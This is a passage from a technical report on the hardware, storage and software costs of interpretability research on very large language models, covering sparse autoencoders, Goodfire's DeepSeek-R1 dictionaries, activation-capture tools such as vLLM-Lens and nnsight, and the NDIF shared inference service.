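Nearly all of an SAE's parameters are in its two matrices, so its parameter count is approximately:

2 × width of the residual stream × number of features

For a width of 7,168, a dictionary of 65,536 features has 0.94 billion parameters, one of 131,072 has 1.9 billion, and one of about a million has 15 billion. Training at 32-bit precision typically takes 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient and two running averages that the optimizer keeps. The smallest dictionary needs about 15 GB and fits on one GPU, while the largest needs 240 GB.

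Training a dictionary takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 11 billion operations per token for the dictionary with 131,072 features. A forward pass through the example model takes nearly seven times as many. For a single layer, collecting activations from the large model therefore takes more computation than training the dictionary. If a group trains one dictionary for each of the 61 layers, however, the training takes about nine times as much computation per token as the forward pass.

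Collecting activations for eight billion tokens at Goodfire's speed would take an eight-GPU node about 159 hours and cost $7,600 to $8,700 at AWS rates for H200s. Training the dictionary for one layer would take eight H100s another eight hours and cost about $400, if each GPU managed 400 trillion operations per second. These estimates exclude 115 TB of storage, failed attempts and staff time. A well-funded outside group could probably still afford one dictionary for one layer, if it had software that could collect activations this quickly.

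### What Gemma Scope cost

The published example of a full set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) comes from much smaller models. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs for Gemma 2, an open-weight family with up to 27 billion parameters. For the 2B and 9B models, they covered the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream at every layer. For the 27B model, they covered only the residual stream at three of its 46 layers.

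Each SAE trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The main release contained more than 400 SAEs, but the team trained more than 2,000 in total, including versions with different numbers of active features. Training a single SAE was manageable. An SAE with 131,072 features on the 9B model took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors. At that rate, training on eight billion tokens would take about 24 hours.

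The complete Gemma Scope project used more than 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Google DeepMind (2024) put it at about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B. GPT-3 took roughly 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10²². At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, this would occupy eight H100s for about seven and a half months. It would cost about $100,000 at the March 2026 price for a one-year contract.

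Storage may have been the larger obstacle for anyone outside a big company. The team saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations at 32 bits per number. Training one SAE on the 9B model without waiting for data required disks delivering more than a gibibyte per second. The team built shared servers to let several training jobs use the same data.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with SAEs and transcoders at every layer. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for it, almost five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion dictionary parameters. That is over 20 times the number of parameters in the five models combined, which is about 44 billion.

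Dictionaries that span several layers need more compute and memory than single-layer ones. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to every later one. This helps with circuit tracing because one feature can represent something that would otherwise reappear at many layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. They kept the growth in computation closer to linear by using specialized code for sparse features, and they started from dictionaries already trained on single layers. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. They also trained dictionaries that span only four layers for all five models.

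On the example model, a cross-layer transcoder with 16,384 features per layer, a small number by Gemma Scope's standards, would have about 229 billion parameters. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same number of features, would have 14 billion in total. McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders gave simpler graphs, in which fewer features accounted for a given share of the influence on the prediction. A group tracing circuits in a very large model could save most of the memory by using separate transcoders, but its graphs would be harder to read.

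### Goodfire's SAEs for DeepSeek-R1

Goodfire had already trained SAEs on larger models, using one layer of each. In January 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* listed layer 50 for the 70B model and layer 19 for the 8B model.

Later in 2025, Goodfire released two SAEs for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. According to its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, they were the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model, and for any model of that size. Goodfire trained the first on R1's activations on a custom reasoning dataset, which it also released, and the second on R1's activations on OpenR1-Math, a large public dataset of mathematical reasoning. The download's name ends in "l37", which suggests that both SAEs read layer 37. Goodfire used its own inference engine and training software, and did not publish the number of tokens or the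 computing cost.

The SAEs had features for behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, in which the model abandons one approach and tries another. Goodfire then used some of these features to steer R1 and noticed two effects it had not seen in other models.

Goodfire usually steers a model from the first token of its response, but this failed with R1. Steering worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning texts begin with "Okay,". Towards the end of this opening, Goodfire also found tokens with unusually strong activations, which in other models appear at the start of a response. Goodfire hypothesizes that the phrase appeared so often in R1's training that the model treats it as part of the prompt. After the opening, Goodfire could activate a division feature while R1 answered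 "What is 1024 times 2?" and change which operation it performed.

The other effect appeared at high steering strengths. Turning up a feature too far usually makes a model fixate on the feature's subject until its text becomes incoherent. With some features, R1 instead returned to its original behaviour first, and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. One such feature made R1 spend less time thinking before it answered a question about the meaning of life. Goodfire suggests that reasoning models may learn to detect their own confusion and correct themselves. If so, steering could be less reliable for suppressing dishonest answers in such models. However, Goodfire had not systematically studied how often either effect occurs or what causes it, so others would need to test these observations on R1 itself.

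Few people could do that, so Goodfire published databases listing the texts that activated each feature most strongly. A researcher with an ordinary computer can search them, judge whether a feature has a consistent meaning and compare the two dictionaries. The databases do not show what a feature does on the researcher's own texts. Goodfire replaced one of the SAE files on 17 April because the original upload was wrong. Such mistakes are hard to spot without running the model.

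Goodfire has also trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking. The company collected activations from one layer for three billion tokens. These took up 33 TB after compression, compared with 43 TB for uncompressed vectors of 7,168 numbers. The collection ran for six hours on ten eight-GPU nodes, or 60 node-hours, which would cost about $2,900 to $3,300 at the AWS rates for H200s. At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of a naive approach, it would have taken 347 days.

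Goodfire saved time by collecting activations from texts written in advance, because a model processes existing text faster than it generates new text. Building a dictionary of a model's reasoning, however, first requires generating the reasoning texts, and the 60 node-hours do not include that step. Goodfire used the resulting features to steer the model's chain of thought during generation, but did not announce a public release of the SAE.

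### Using experts instead of learned features

MoE models contain thousands of separate experts, and if each expert has a recognisable job, researchers could study the experts without training a dictionary. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested this idea at the University of Hamburg in *The Expert Strikes Back*.

They first trained probes on individual neurons, the numbers inside an expert or a dense feed-forward layer. The probes covered 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of computer code, in 12 models, and each could use a limited number of neurons, from one to 64. In dense models, single-neuron probes often did poorly, which suggests that information about a concept was spread across many neurons. In MoE models, one neuron was often nearly enough. This advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts per token. It also held in a comparison of OLMoE-1B-7B,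 which has about one billion active parameters, with the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many.

Part of this difference may come from how the test was designed. The team chose the best layer for each concept, and in MoE models also the best expert, which gives those models many more chances to contain a good neuron. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted.

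The researchers then labelled whole experts in three models, the largest of which had 30 billion parameters. They measured how strongly an expert contributed to the residual stream as

gᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖,

which is the router's weight multiplied by the length of the expert's output vector. For each expert, they gave a language model the 20 texts with the highest scores, along with the words that the expert promoted most at those points, and asked for a one-sentence description. A second step tested whether a language model could use the description to distinguish ten new texts that activated the expert from ten that activated others. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

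Many experts had narrow tasks. One closed brackets in LaTeX, and another completed the names of Iranian provinces and districts. The team also wrote new prompts based on the descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE. The matching expert was usually among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On prompts written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the descriptions predict when an expert is active, but the team calculated contributions without removing or replacing any experts, so it did not directly test whether the model needs them.

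The method would require few resources on a large model. For each token of the example model, software would have to save only 464 scores and the identities of the selected experts, about 1.4 KB compared with 874 KB for the residual stream at every layer. Researchers would have 14,848 experts to describe, compared with eight million features in dictionaries of 131,072 features at all 61 layers. The labels are coarser, since one sentence has to describe everything an expert with tens of millions of parameters does. Herbst and colleagues do not claim that each expert has only one function.

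The analysis still requires running the model. Herbst and colleagues left out DeepSeek-V3 and other very large MoE models because they lacked the GPU memory and computing power. They expect their findings to hold for those models, which select experts about as sparsely as the ones they tested, but results from the smaller models alone can't confirm this.

### What a published dictionary saves

Researchers who use a published dictionary don't have to collect and store activations or try out training settings to make their own. The files are small compared with the model. At 16 bits, a dictionary of 65,536 features for DeepSeek-R1 would take about 1.9 GB. An ordinary computer can use it to convert saved activations into features.

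New text still has to pass through the model to produce those activations, but reading features requires only the layers up to the SAE. For an SAE at layer 37, that is about 38 of 61 layers if the numbering starts at zero. At 8 bits, this part of R1 takes roughly 420 GB and would fit on eight H100s, which cannot hold the whole model. A probe at layer 37 needs the same layers. Researchers need the later layers too when they steer the model, patch a feature or measure how much the SAE's errors damage the predictions.

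Reusing a dictionary correctly also depends on how its developers prepared the data. Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, excludes unusually large activations, but its developers did not specify the threshold. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore tests cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size. Such checks are easy with the 8-billion-parameter model in that study, but they are a noticeable expense with a model that costs $50 an hour to run.

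Finally, a dictionary is trained on one version of a model, and it may describe a new version less well. DeepSeek had released six models with the V3 architecture, including a May update of R1, by the time *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on merging DeepSeek models, appeared in June. An old dictionary can still save work. McDougall and colleagues made SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by continuing to train their base-model SAEs, which was faster than starting again. They still had to generate responses with each chat model and collect new activations from it. For a model of R1's size, those are the steps that need the large machine.

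## Software for reading activations across many GPUs

A group with enough GPU memory to run a large model also needs software to read the model's activations. For small models, the usual method is a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen part of the model finishes computing. PyTorch, the framework most researchers use, passes that part's inputs and outputs to the hook. The hook can save the output, for example to train a probe, or return an altered version, which the model then uses in place of the original.

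Reading activations on one GPU takes a few lines of code. If a researcher runs 32 prompts of 100 tokens through a model with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a hook on layer 20 receives a block of 32 × 100 × 4,096 numbers. The vector for the 15th token of the third prompt is row 15 of the third slice. PyTorch offers hooks only at the boundaries of the parts that the model's developer defined. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that a hook can't reach a value computed inside one of those parts.

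### Why hooks break in fast inference engines

Engines such as vLLM and SGLang get much of their speed from rearranging a model's computation, and this causes several problems for hooks.

First, many requests share a batch. The engine joins their tokens into one long list, so if three requests contribute five tokens, one token and three tokens, a hook receives nine rows that aren't labelled by request. The mixture changes from one pass to the next as some requests finish and others start. Engines also split long prompts into chunks, so one document's activations may come from several passes. When Goodfire collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, it had to record where every row came from and reassemble the documents afterwards.

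With tensor parallelism, a hook that runs before the GPUs have added up their partial results saves numbers that are not yet the layer's output. If it runs afterwards, every GPU has the same vector, so hooks on eight GPUs save eight copies. Some values are never combined, because each GPU handles different attention heads. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), researchers studied attention in a 35-billion-parameter MoE model on two H100s. They saved each GPU's share of the queries and keys, the vectors from which a model computes attention, and joined the halves later.

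Engines are also designed to avoid running Python code for every token. A GPU can finish a small operation faster than Python can start the next, so the engine records the sequence of operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replays it. Ordinary Python hooks don't run during a replay, so using them requires the engine to start each operation separately. Goodfire accepted this because it only processed existing text, and the recordings mainly help when a model generates new tokens.

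Other changes can produce wrong data without an error message. vLLM keeps a layer's latest update and the rest of the residual stream in two separate tensors (blocks of numbers), so the steering code for *VERS* (2026) edits their sum. A hook that saved only one of the tensors would return vectors of the right size with part of the content missing.

Finally, the data has to leave the GPU, and the whole engine slows down if the model waits while each activation moves to the computer's main memory. Goodfire's version first copies activations to a spare area of GPU memory, and separate threads then transfer, compress and store them while the model continues. DMI-Lib, by Yu and colleagues, uses a similar design. In offline tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, capturing seven values per layer added at most 6.8% overhead. But the link to main memory has limited bandwidth, and the overhead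 reached 575% to 726% when the team captured values at 325 points, including full attention patterns, as the model read its prompts.

### Research libraries built on PyTorch

Most interpretability researchers avoid these problems by running models as ordinary PyTorch code. Some attach hooks directly to models from Hugging Face's Transformers library. TransformerLens gives the internal values of many models uniform names, so the same analysis code works on each. With nnsight, a researcher writes code as if the activations were already available, and the library runs it at the right moments during the forward pass. nnsight works with any PyTorch model, can compute gradients, and can send the same code to a remote service.

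This flexibility slows generation. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) found that steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B increased the time between tokens by 154% with nnsight and 443% with TransformerLens, compared with unmodified vLLM. Their own system, which builds the intervention into vLLM's recorded operations, increased it by only 1.2%. Yu and colleagues captured seven values per layer and used plain Hugging Face code as their baseline. They found smaller overheads of 34% to 60% for PyTorch hooks and 54% to 71% for nnsight. Both teams were promoting their own tools, but both attribute the slowdown to Python code interrupting the GPU's work.

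Such delays are mostly an inconvenience with an 8-billion-parameter model, but they multiply a large bill when the model occupies 16 GPUs. The research library may also be unable to spread a model of that size over several machines.

### How vLLM-Lens works

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, released vLLM-Lens, a free vLLM plugin that reads and changes a model's residual stream. Alan Cooney developed it, partly because the institute wanted to study behaviour that had appeared only in very large models. It supports tensor, pipeline, expert and data parallelism, and its developers said they knew of no other interpretability tool that supported all four.

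The researcher sends vLLM a normal request with extra settings that list the layers to record or the steering vectors to add. The plugin intercepts the request and removes these settings. It then installs PyTorch hooks if they are missing and sends any steering vectors to vLLM's worker processes, which usually run one per GPU.

During the forward pass, the hooks must find each request's rows in the shared batch. vLLM already keeps a list of where each request's tokens begin and a list of request names, and the plugin reads both. In the earlier example with five, one and three tokens, the boundaries are 0, 5, 6 and 9. If only the third request uses steering, the hook adds the vector to the last three rows and leaves the other six unchanged. One batch can therefore contain ordinary questions, probes and several steering experiments.

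Under tensor parallelism, each GPU's process has a number called its rank. vLLM-Lens records activations only on rank 0, after the GPUs have combined their results, because every GPU then has the same residual stream. Steering has to run on every rank, because if it ran only on rank 0, the other GPUs would continue from the unaltered vector and the model would combine inconsistent results.

The hooks move recorded activations to main memory and compress them without loss. When a request finishes, the plugin collects that request's activations from the worker processes. vLLM sometimes computes slightly more tokens than it needs, so the plugin removes the extra activations before returning the rest with the generated text.

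vLLM-Lens also connects to Inspect, the institute's software for testing models. Researchers had often generated text in vLLM and then loaded the model again in Hugging Face Transformers to examine its activations. With the plugin, they can question a model and run a deception probe on its answers in one session. They can also use activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations that a researcher inserts into them.

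### What the vLLM-Lens benchmarks measured

The developers first compared the speed of vLLM-Lens with that of three other programs on OPT-30B, a dense model that Meta released in 2022 and that fits on one large GPU. Each program generated 1,000 completions of prompts from the Alpaca dataset, a collection of written instructions, and saved the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times faster than nnsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM with no recording.

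To make the comparison reasonably fair, the developers started the PyTorch-based programs with batches of 512 prompts and halved the batch size until the job fitted in memory. Much of the difference probably comes from vLLM, which the developers describe as roughly ten times faster than Hugging Face Transformers. That would also explain why the gaps are much larger than those Blum and colleagues found when they measured the delay per token.

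The second benchmark used large models on a cluster with four H100s per node. The developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing conversations. The GPU-hours in the table are calculated from the developers' times and GPU counts.

| Model | Parameters | Nodes | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 1 | 2 | 1:58 | 0.07 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120B | 1 | 4 | 1:56 | 0.13 |
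| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 4 | 16 | 3:22 | 0.90 |
| GLM-5 (FP8) | 745B | 5 | 20 | 5:43 | 1.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1T | 4 | 16 | 4:26 | 1.18 |

For the three largest models, the developers used tensor parallelism inside each node and pipeline parallelism between nodes, which is common practice according to vLLM. Kimi K2.5 has 37 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B but needed 18 times as many GPU-hours. At the AWS rate of about $6 per H100-hour, the evaluation would cost $7 on Kimi K2.5 and $11 on GLM-5. The developers did not say whether the times include loading the weights, which could take longer than the evaluation.

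The developers took these measurements themselves on Isambard, a British computing cluster. They had tuned vLLM-Lens on the same cluster and acknowledged that this may favour it. They also expected its advantage to grow in realistic audits, where different samples need different operations at the same time. They made no direct comparison on several nodes because nnsight's vLLM version ran out of memory with more than about 100 samples, even with small models.

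The speed advantage of vLLM-Lens over nnsight was also likely to shrink. The developers tried an unreleased version of nnsight, which matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four.

### Other tools by late 2026

nnsight had rebuilt its vLLM support in December 2025 and added tensor parallelism. When vLLM-Lens appeared, it still lacked pipeline parallelism and worked with only one version of vLLM, which excluded the newest models. The benchmark used nnsight 0.6.3, and the library had reached version 0.8.4 by 23 November 2026, so the 10.6-fold difference is probably out of date. The description of nnsight 0.8.4 lists the vLLM version among its features but mentions neither its speed nor pipeline parallelism. TransformerLens remained much slower than vLLM in Blum and colleagues' tests in July.

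vLLM itself long offered no way in. In March 2026, *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), a paper on an open-source IBM plugin, stated that vLLM gave users no access to attention or activations. The plugin provided it at a high cost in Yu and colleagues' tests. With one request per second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 milliseconds normally.

vLLM then added its own extraction feature in version 0.18.0. The engineers reused a mechanism for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. Some draft models take the large model's activations as input, so vLLM could already pass these on. As Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains, the feature sends them to a dummy draft model. The dummy makes no guesses. It stores the activations in its own key-value cache, and an existing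 vLLM component writes them to disk.

The design lets vLLM manage the memory that activations take up, which can be considerable. For an 8,192-token text, four layers of a model with a width of 4,096 produce 268 MB of activations, and four layers of DeepSeek-R1, which has a width of 7,168, would produce 470 MB. vLLM Hook's developers object that the dummy model leaves less GPU memory for the ordinary key-value cache.

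vLLM's feature for extracting hidden states at first saved only the prompt's activations. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, it can now include generated tokens and write to disk in the background, but users have to turn off the splitting of long prompts into chunks. It cannot steer a model, because it only reads activations. Schmitt-Ulms lists support for several GPUs within one node but not across nodes. One node is still enough for DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K3 if a group can rent a recent one with enough memory.

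Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, used much cheaper hardware. They recorded every layer of Llama 3.1 70B on four 48 GB workstation GPUs while the model generated about 21 tokens per second. Each type of activation took about 2 GB for 1,500 tokens across 80 layers. They waited until generation had finished to convert the saved vectors into word predictions with the logit lens, a technique that shows which word the model ranks highest at each layer. Their headline speedup of 41 times is relative to an older method that reruns the model for each layer, so it is of little use for comparing their system with vLLM-Lens.

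Plugins of this kind need constant maintenance because they depend on vLLM's internal code. vLLM 0.26.0 contained 411 changes from 212 contributors. It also added support for Inkling, and a new model family may arrange its layers in ways that existing hooks do not support.

### Analyses that still lack fast multi-node tools

vLLM-Lens works only on the residual stream. Users can add other hooks, but they have to edit its source code, and vLLM-Lens's own documentation recommends nnsight or TransformerLens to people who need more flexibility.

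vLLM-Lens should already support some activation patching, because it can add a different vector at a chosen layer and token in each request. To replace the residual stream a₂ at one location with a₁ from another run, a researcher can add a₁ − a₂, which gives the same result apart from rounding. A full map of 6,100 locations could therefore run as 6,100 requests in shared batches. The developers have not published a test of this.

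Gradients are harder because they still require ordinary PyTorch code. This route is improving. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that the October release of Hugging Face Transformers reduced the memory that MoE models need for a backward pass and made it possible to train small add-on networks on top of 8-bit weights. Neither change gives researchers an equivalent of vLLM-Lens for gradients, and no benchmarks for the tools discussed here measure the speed of a backward pass through a trillion-parameter model on several nodes.

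Attention patterns show how much each token draws on each earlier one. Inference engines use FlashAttention, which computes these scores in small blocks and discards them without storing the full grid. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* notes that neither vLLM's extraction feature nor ProjectDMX's own DMI software can capture the patterns without changes to the attention code, for this reason. Storing the full grids would often be impractical anyway. At 16 bits, the grids from all of Llama 3.1 405B's layers and heads take 32 GB for a 1,000-token prompt and 3.2 TB for a 10,000-token prompt.

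Blum and colleagues avoid this by saving only attention scores above a threshold. The scores that one token assigns to earlier tokens add up to 1, so at most 100 of them can exceed a threshold of 0.01, however long the text is. On Llama 3.1 8B with prompts of 16,000 tokens, saving scores this way reduced throughput by 5.2%, while recomputing them reduced it by 19.9%. The threshold discards attention that a model spreads thinly over many tokens. The largest model they tested had 123 billion parameters and ran on eight A100s in one machine.

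Software can often report which experts the router selected. NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0*, a system for running models at scale, returns this information for use in reinforcement learning. Blum and colleagues' system can also change the router's scores. But the method that Herbst and colleagues used to label experts requires the length of each expert's output, and removing or patching an expert requires the output itself. In the vLLM code that *VERS* describes, the hook acts only after the engine has combined the selected experts' outputs. To get each expert's output separately, a researcher has to change the code that combines them and, under expert parallelism, also collect the results from different GPUs.

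### How much of the barrier was software

Until 2026, software was probably a larger obstacle than hardware to probing and steering models of up to a trillion parameters. Researchers could already rent the hardware, and the Kimi K2.5 evaluation used little of it. Even if slower software had made that job eight times as expensive, it would have cost less than $60. The hard part was getting activations out of a model spread over several machines. Goodfire did this with its own modified copy of SGLang, which took engineering skill that few academic groups could spare. vLLM-Lens made a similar capability available to anyone who can install a Python package.

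Speed matters more for large collections of activations. Collecting activations from eight billion tokens for a sparse autoencoder costs about $8,000 at Goodfire's rate, but would cost $64,000 with software eight times slower. A faster engine removes most of that difference, but it doesn't reduce the storage needed or the cost of training dictionaries for many layers.

Hardware still sets a minimum price for even the smallest experiment. The shortest AWS reservation is one day, which costs about $2,300 for 16 H100s, although the evaluation took less than five minutes. Kimi K3 would not fit on those 16 GPUs. To work with gradients or single experts, a group has to write much of the multi-node software itself and test it on machines that cost around $100 an hour.

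## Shared inference services that expose model internals

A shared inference service loads a large model once and lets many researchers run experiments on it over the internet. The service's staff maintain the GPUs, the weights and the software that splits the model across GPUs. Unlike a commercial API, it lets users read and change activations, so a researcher with a laptop can study a model that fills a whole node.

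Sharing suits interpretability research because many experiments use the model only in short bursts. If a researcher sends a request that takes two seconds, then spends two minutes studying the result and writing the next request, the model is busy for less than 2% of that time. Thirty people working this way would keep it busy about half the time. If they split the cost of an eight-H200 node evenly at AWS's reservation rates, each would pay about $14,000 to $16,000 a year.

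The main service of this kind is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which a team at Northeastern University in Boston runs on GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. The nnsight library can send experiments to NDIF to run remotely. NDIF's director argued in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) that hardware and engineering problems put models above about 100 billion parameters out of reach for most academics, even when the weights are public.

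### How research code becomes an intervention graph

A PyTorch hook normally runs in the same program as the model. A shared service instead has to receive a description of the experiment from a remote computer and run it inside a model that is already loaded. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built nnsight and NDIF, call their format for these descriptions an intervention graph.

They start from the model's own computation graph, C = (V, A, E). V is the set of values, such as the residual stream after layer 20. A is the set of operations, such as a matrix multiplication. E is the set of arrows that connect values to operations. The experiment is a second, much smaller graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′), and two sets of arrows join it to the model:

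getters ⊆ V × A′ (a value from the model goes into an operation in the experiment)

setters ⊆ V′ × A (a value from the experiment goes into an operation in the model)

A probe needs only a getter, which reads activations. Steering needs a getter to read the residual stream x, an operation to compute x + αv, and a setter to write the result back. An experiment can also read at one layer and write at another. For example, Blum and colleagues describe conditional steering, which compares an activation with a condition vector and adds a refusal vector at a later layer only if the two match.

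The combined graph can't contain a loop. An experiment can use layer 20's output to change layer 40, but not the reverse in the same pass, because layer 40 depends on layer 20.

Researchers don't have to write the graph themselves, because nnsight builds it from ordinary-looking Python. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate this with an experiment that changes three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. A slightly shortened version looks like this:

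```
with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    wide = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input
    wide[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    answer = lm.lm_head.output[:, -1].argmax().save()
```

The first line gives the prompt and sets nnsight to use NDIF. The second selects the wide vector inside the feed-forward part of layer 16, just before the down projection matrix shrinks it back to the length of the residual stream. The third sets three of that vector's numbers to 10 at the last token. The fourth saves the highest-scoring next token. With the change, the model completes the sentence with "lie" instead of "truth".

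The arithmetic of the intervention is simple. If hᵢ is a neuron's original value and dᵢ is the column of the down projection that belongs to it, the update that layer 16 adds to the residual stream changes by

Σ (10 − hᵢ) · dᵢ, summed over the three neurons.

nnsight records the operations in these lines and runs them only when the indented block ends. Until then, the researcher's computer holds an empty version of the model, with the shape and number format of every weight matrix but none of the weights. nnsight can use it to check the experiment for mistakes, such as adding two vectors of different lengths, before sending it.

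### What happens to a request

nnsight converts the graph into JSON, a common text format, and sends it to NDIF's web server. The server puts the request in a queue, and a routing program passes it to the right model. For the three-neuron experiment, the request contains little more than a prompt, the name of a layer, three positions and the number 10.

NDIF uses tensor parallelism to split a very large model into shards, each holding a slice of the weights. The first shard receives the request and forwards it to the others. All the shards wait for the complete graph before they start.

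The difficult step is reading a value that is spread over several GPUs. Suppose eight GPUs share Llama 3.1 405B and a researcher wants to change the same three positions in its wide feed-forward vector, which has 53,248 numbers. Each GPU holds 6,656 of them, so positions 394 and 5,490 are on the first GPU, and position 8,929 is on the second, at position 2,273 of that GPU's slice. NDIF gathers the slices into a full vector, applies the change and splits the vector again, so the researcher can use the same code for a model on one GPU or eight. This adds some communication at every layer the experiment accesses.

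As the model runs, the software deletes each intermediate value once no remaining operation needs it, except for values the researcher marked with `.save()`. The first shard collects the saved values and notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads them and runs the rest of the program.

The size of the download depends heavily on what the researcher saves. The example above returns a single number. Saving the model's full output would return a score for each of 128,000 vocabulary entries at each of about five tokens, or 1.3 MB at 16 bits per score. For a 1,000-token prompt, the full output takes 256 MB.

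Experiments that need many passes can run as a session, which bundles the passes into one request and keeps intermediate results on the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give sample code that trains a LoRA, a pair of small matrices added to an existing model, on the last feed-forward block of Llama 3.1 70B. The model's width is 8,192 and the LoRA's inner dimension is 4, so the two matrices have 65,536 parameters in total. NDIF creates and trains the matrices alongside the model and returns only the trained parameters.

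The paper also includes sample code for training a linear probe on Llama 3.1 405B. The code sets the activation vector's length to 4,096, but the model's is 16,384, so the code illustrates the method and can't be the record of a successful experiment.

Because nnsight runs a model as PyTorch code, a remote experiment can also use gradients, which vLLM-Lens doesn't offer. Another of the paper's examples collects activations and their gradients remotely for attribution patching. Memory would limit such a job on a very large model. Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits leaves about 205 GB of usable memory on a node with eight H200s. If the backward pass needs the equivalent of 20 saved vectors per layer, as in the earlier illustration, each token takes 83 MB, so the node has room for about 2,500 tokens at a time. The 16-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 is too large for the node.

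### How users share one copy

If one researcher's change to a model stayed in place, the next researcher would get wrong results without knowing it. NDIF prevents this by attaching an experiment's hooks just before it runs and removing them afterwards. An experiment that edits weights works on a copy of those weights. Small edits need little extra memory. A copy of one down projection in Llama 3.1 405B takes 1.7 GB at 16 bits.

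The version of NDIF that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe runs one request at a time. They planned to put several users' prompts in the same batch and track which rows belong to each user, much as vLLM-Lens does. Each user's gradients would also have to be kept separate.

A test of the queue simulated between one and 100 users of Llama 3.1 8B on a single 48 GB workstation GPU. The users sent prompts of up to 24 tokens and saved the output of a random layer. As the number of users increased, the median response time rose roughly in proportion, and response times became less predictable.

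These were very small requests. If 100 people each sent one that took two seconds, the last would wait more than three minutes. Sessions are longer, so they make the wait worse. At one second per run, a session for the 6,100-run patching map described earlier would occupy the model for an hour and 42 minutes, and everyone else would presumably have to wait.

Licences are a smaller obstacle. Meta, for example, asks people to request access to Llama on Hugging Face, the website that distributes most open weights. nnsight has to download the model's description from Hugging Face before it can send a request to NDIF, so people without the developer's permission can't use NDIF's copy either.

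### What the benchmarks measured

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with the usual university arrangement, in which a researcher gets exclusive use of a cluster node and loads the model there. They used Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on a node with four H100s. The task was activation patching on a batch of 32 short sentences that test whether a model can identify who received an object. An appendix repeats the comparison for two Llama 3.1 models.

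The table gives some of their results in seconds. The last column, calculated from the other four, shows how many batches a researcher could run before the private node, including its loading time, became faster.

| Model | Set-up, private node | Set-up, NDIF | One batch, private node | One batch, NDIF | Batches until private node is faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 1 |
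| OPT 2.7B | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 5 |
| OPT 13B | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 17 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 | 0.4 | 1.89 | 2.74 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 | 0.7 | 1.99 | 2.37 | 114 |

NDIF saves time because the model is already loaded. Loading takes longer for larger models, while NDIF's set-up takes less than a second at every size. Patching itself is slower through NDIF because the request and results have to travel over the network. The paper describes this delay as roughly constant, though for the OPT models it ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 seconds and is longest for the largest model.

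The paper also states that remote execution improves running time for models with three billion parameters or more. In its own measurements, however, patching took longer through NDIF at every model size. When set-up time is added to the time for one batch, NDIF is clearly faster for models with 1.3 billion parameters or more.

Cost aside, a researcher who runs hundreds of batches in an afternoon would therefore finish sooner on a private node if one were available immediately. But few academic groups have standing access to four H100s, and those that do may wait hours for a turn.

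The largest model in these tests has 70 billion parameters and fits on one node, so the benchmarks don't show how NDIF performs with Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-R1, the models for which researchers need it most. Gathering and splitting vectors across more GPUs could add to the delay. The paper mentions a pilot programme for the 405B model but doesn't report any measurements from it.

### Two earlier designs: Petals and Garcon

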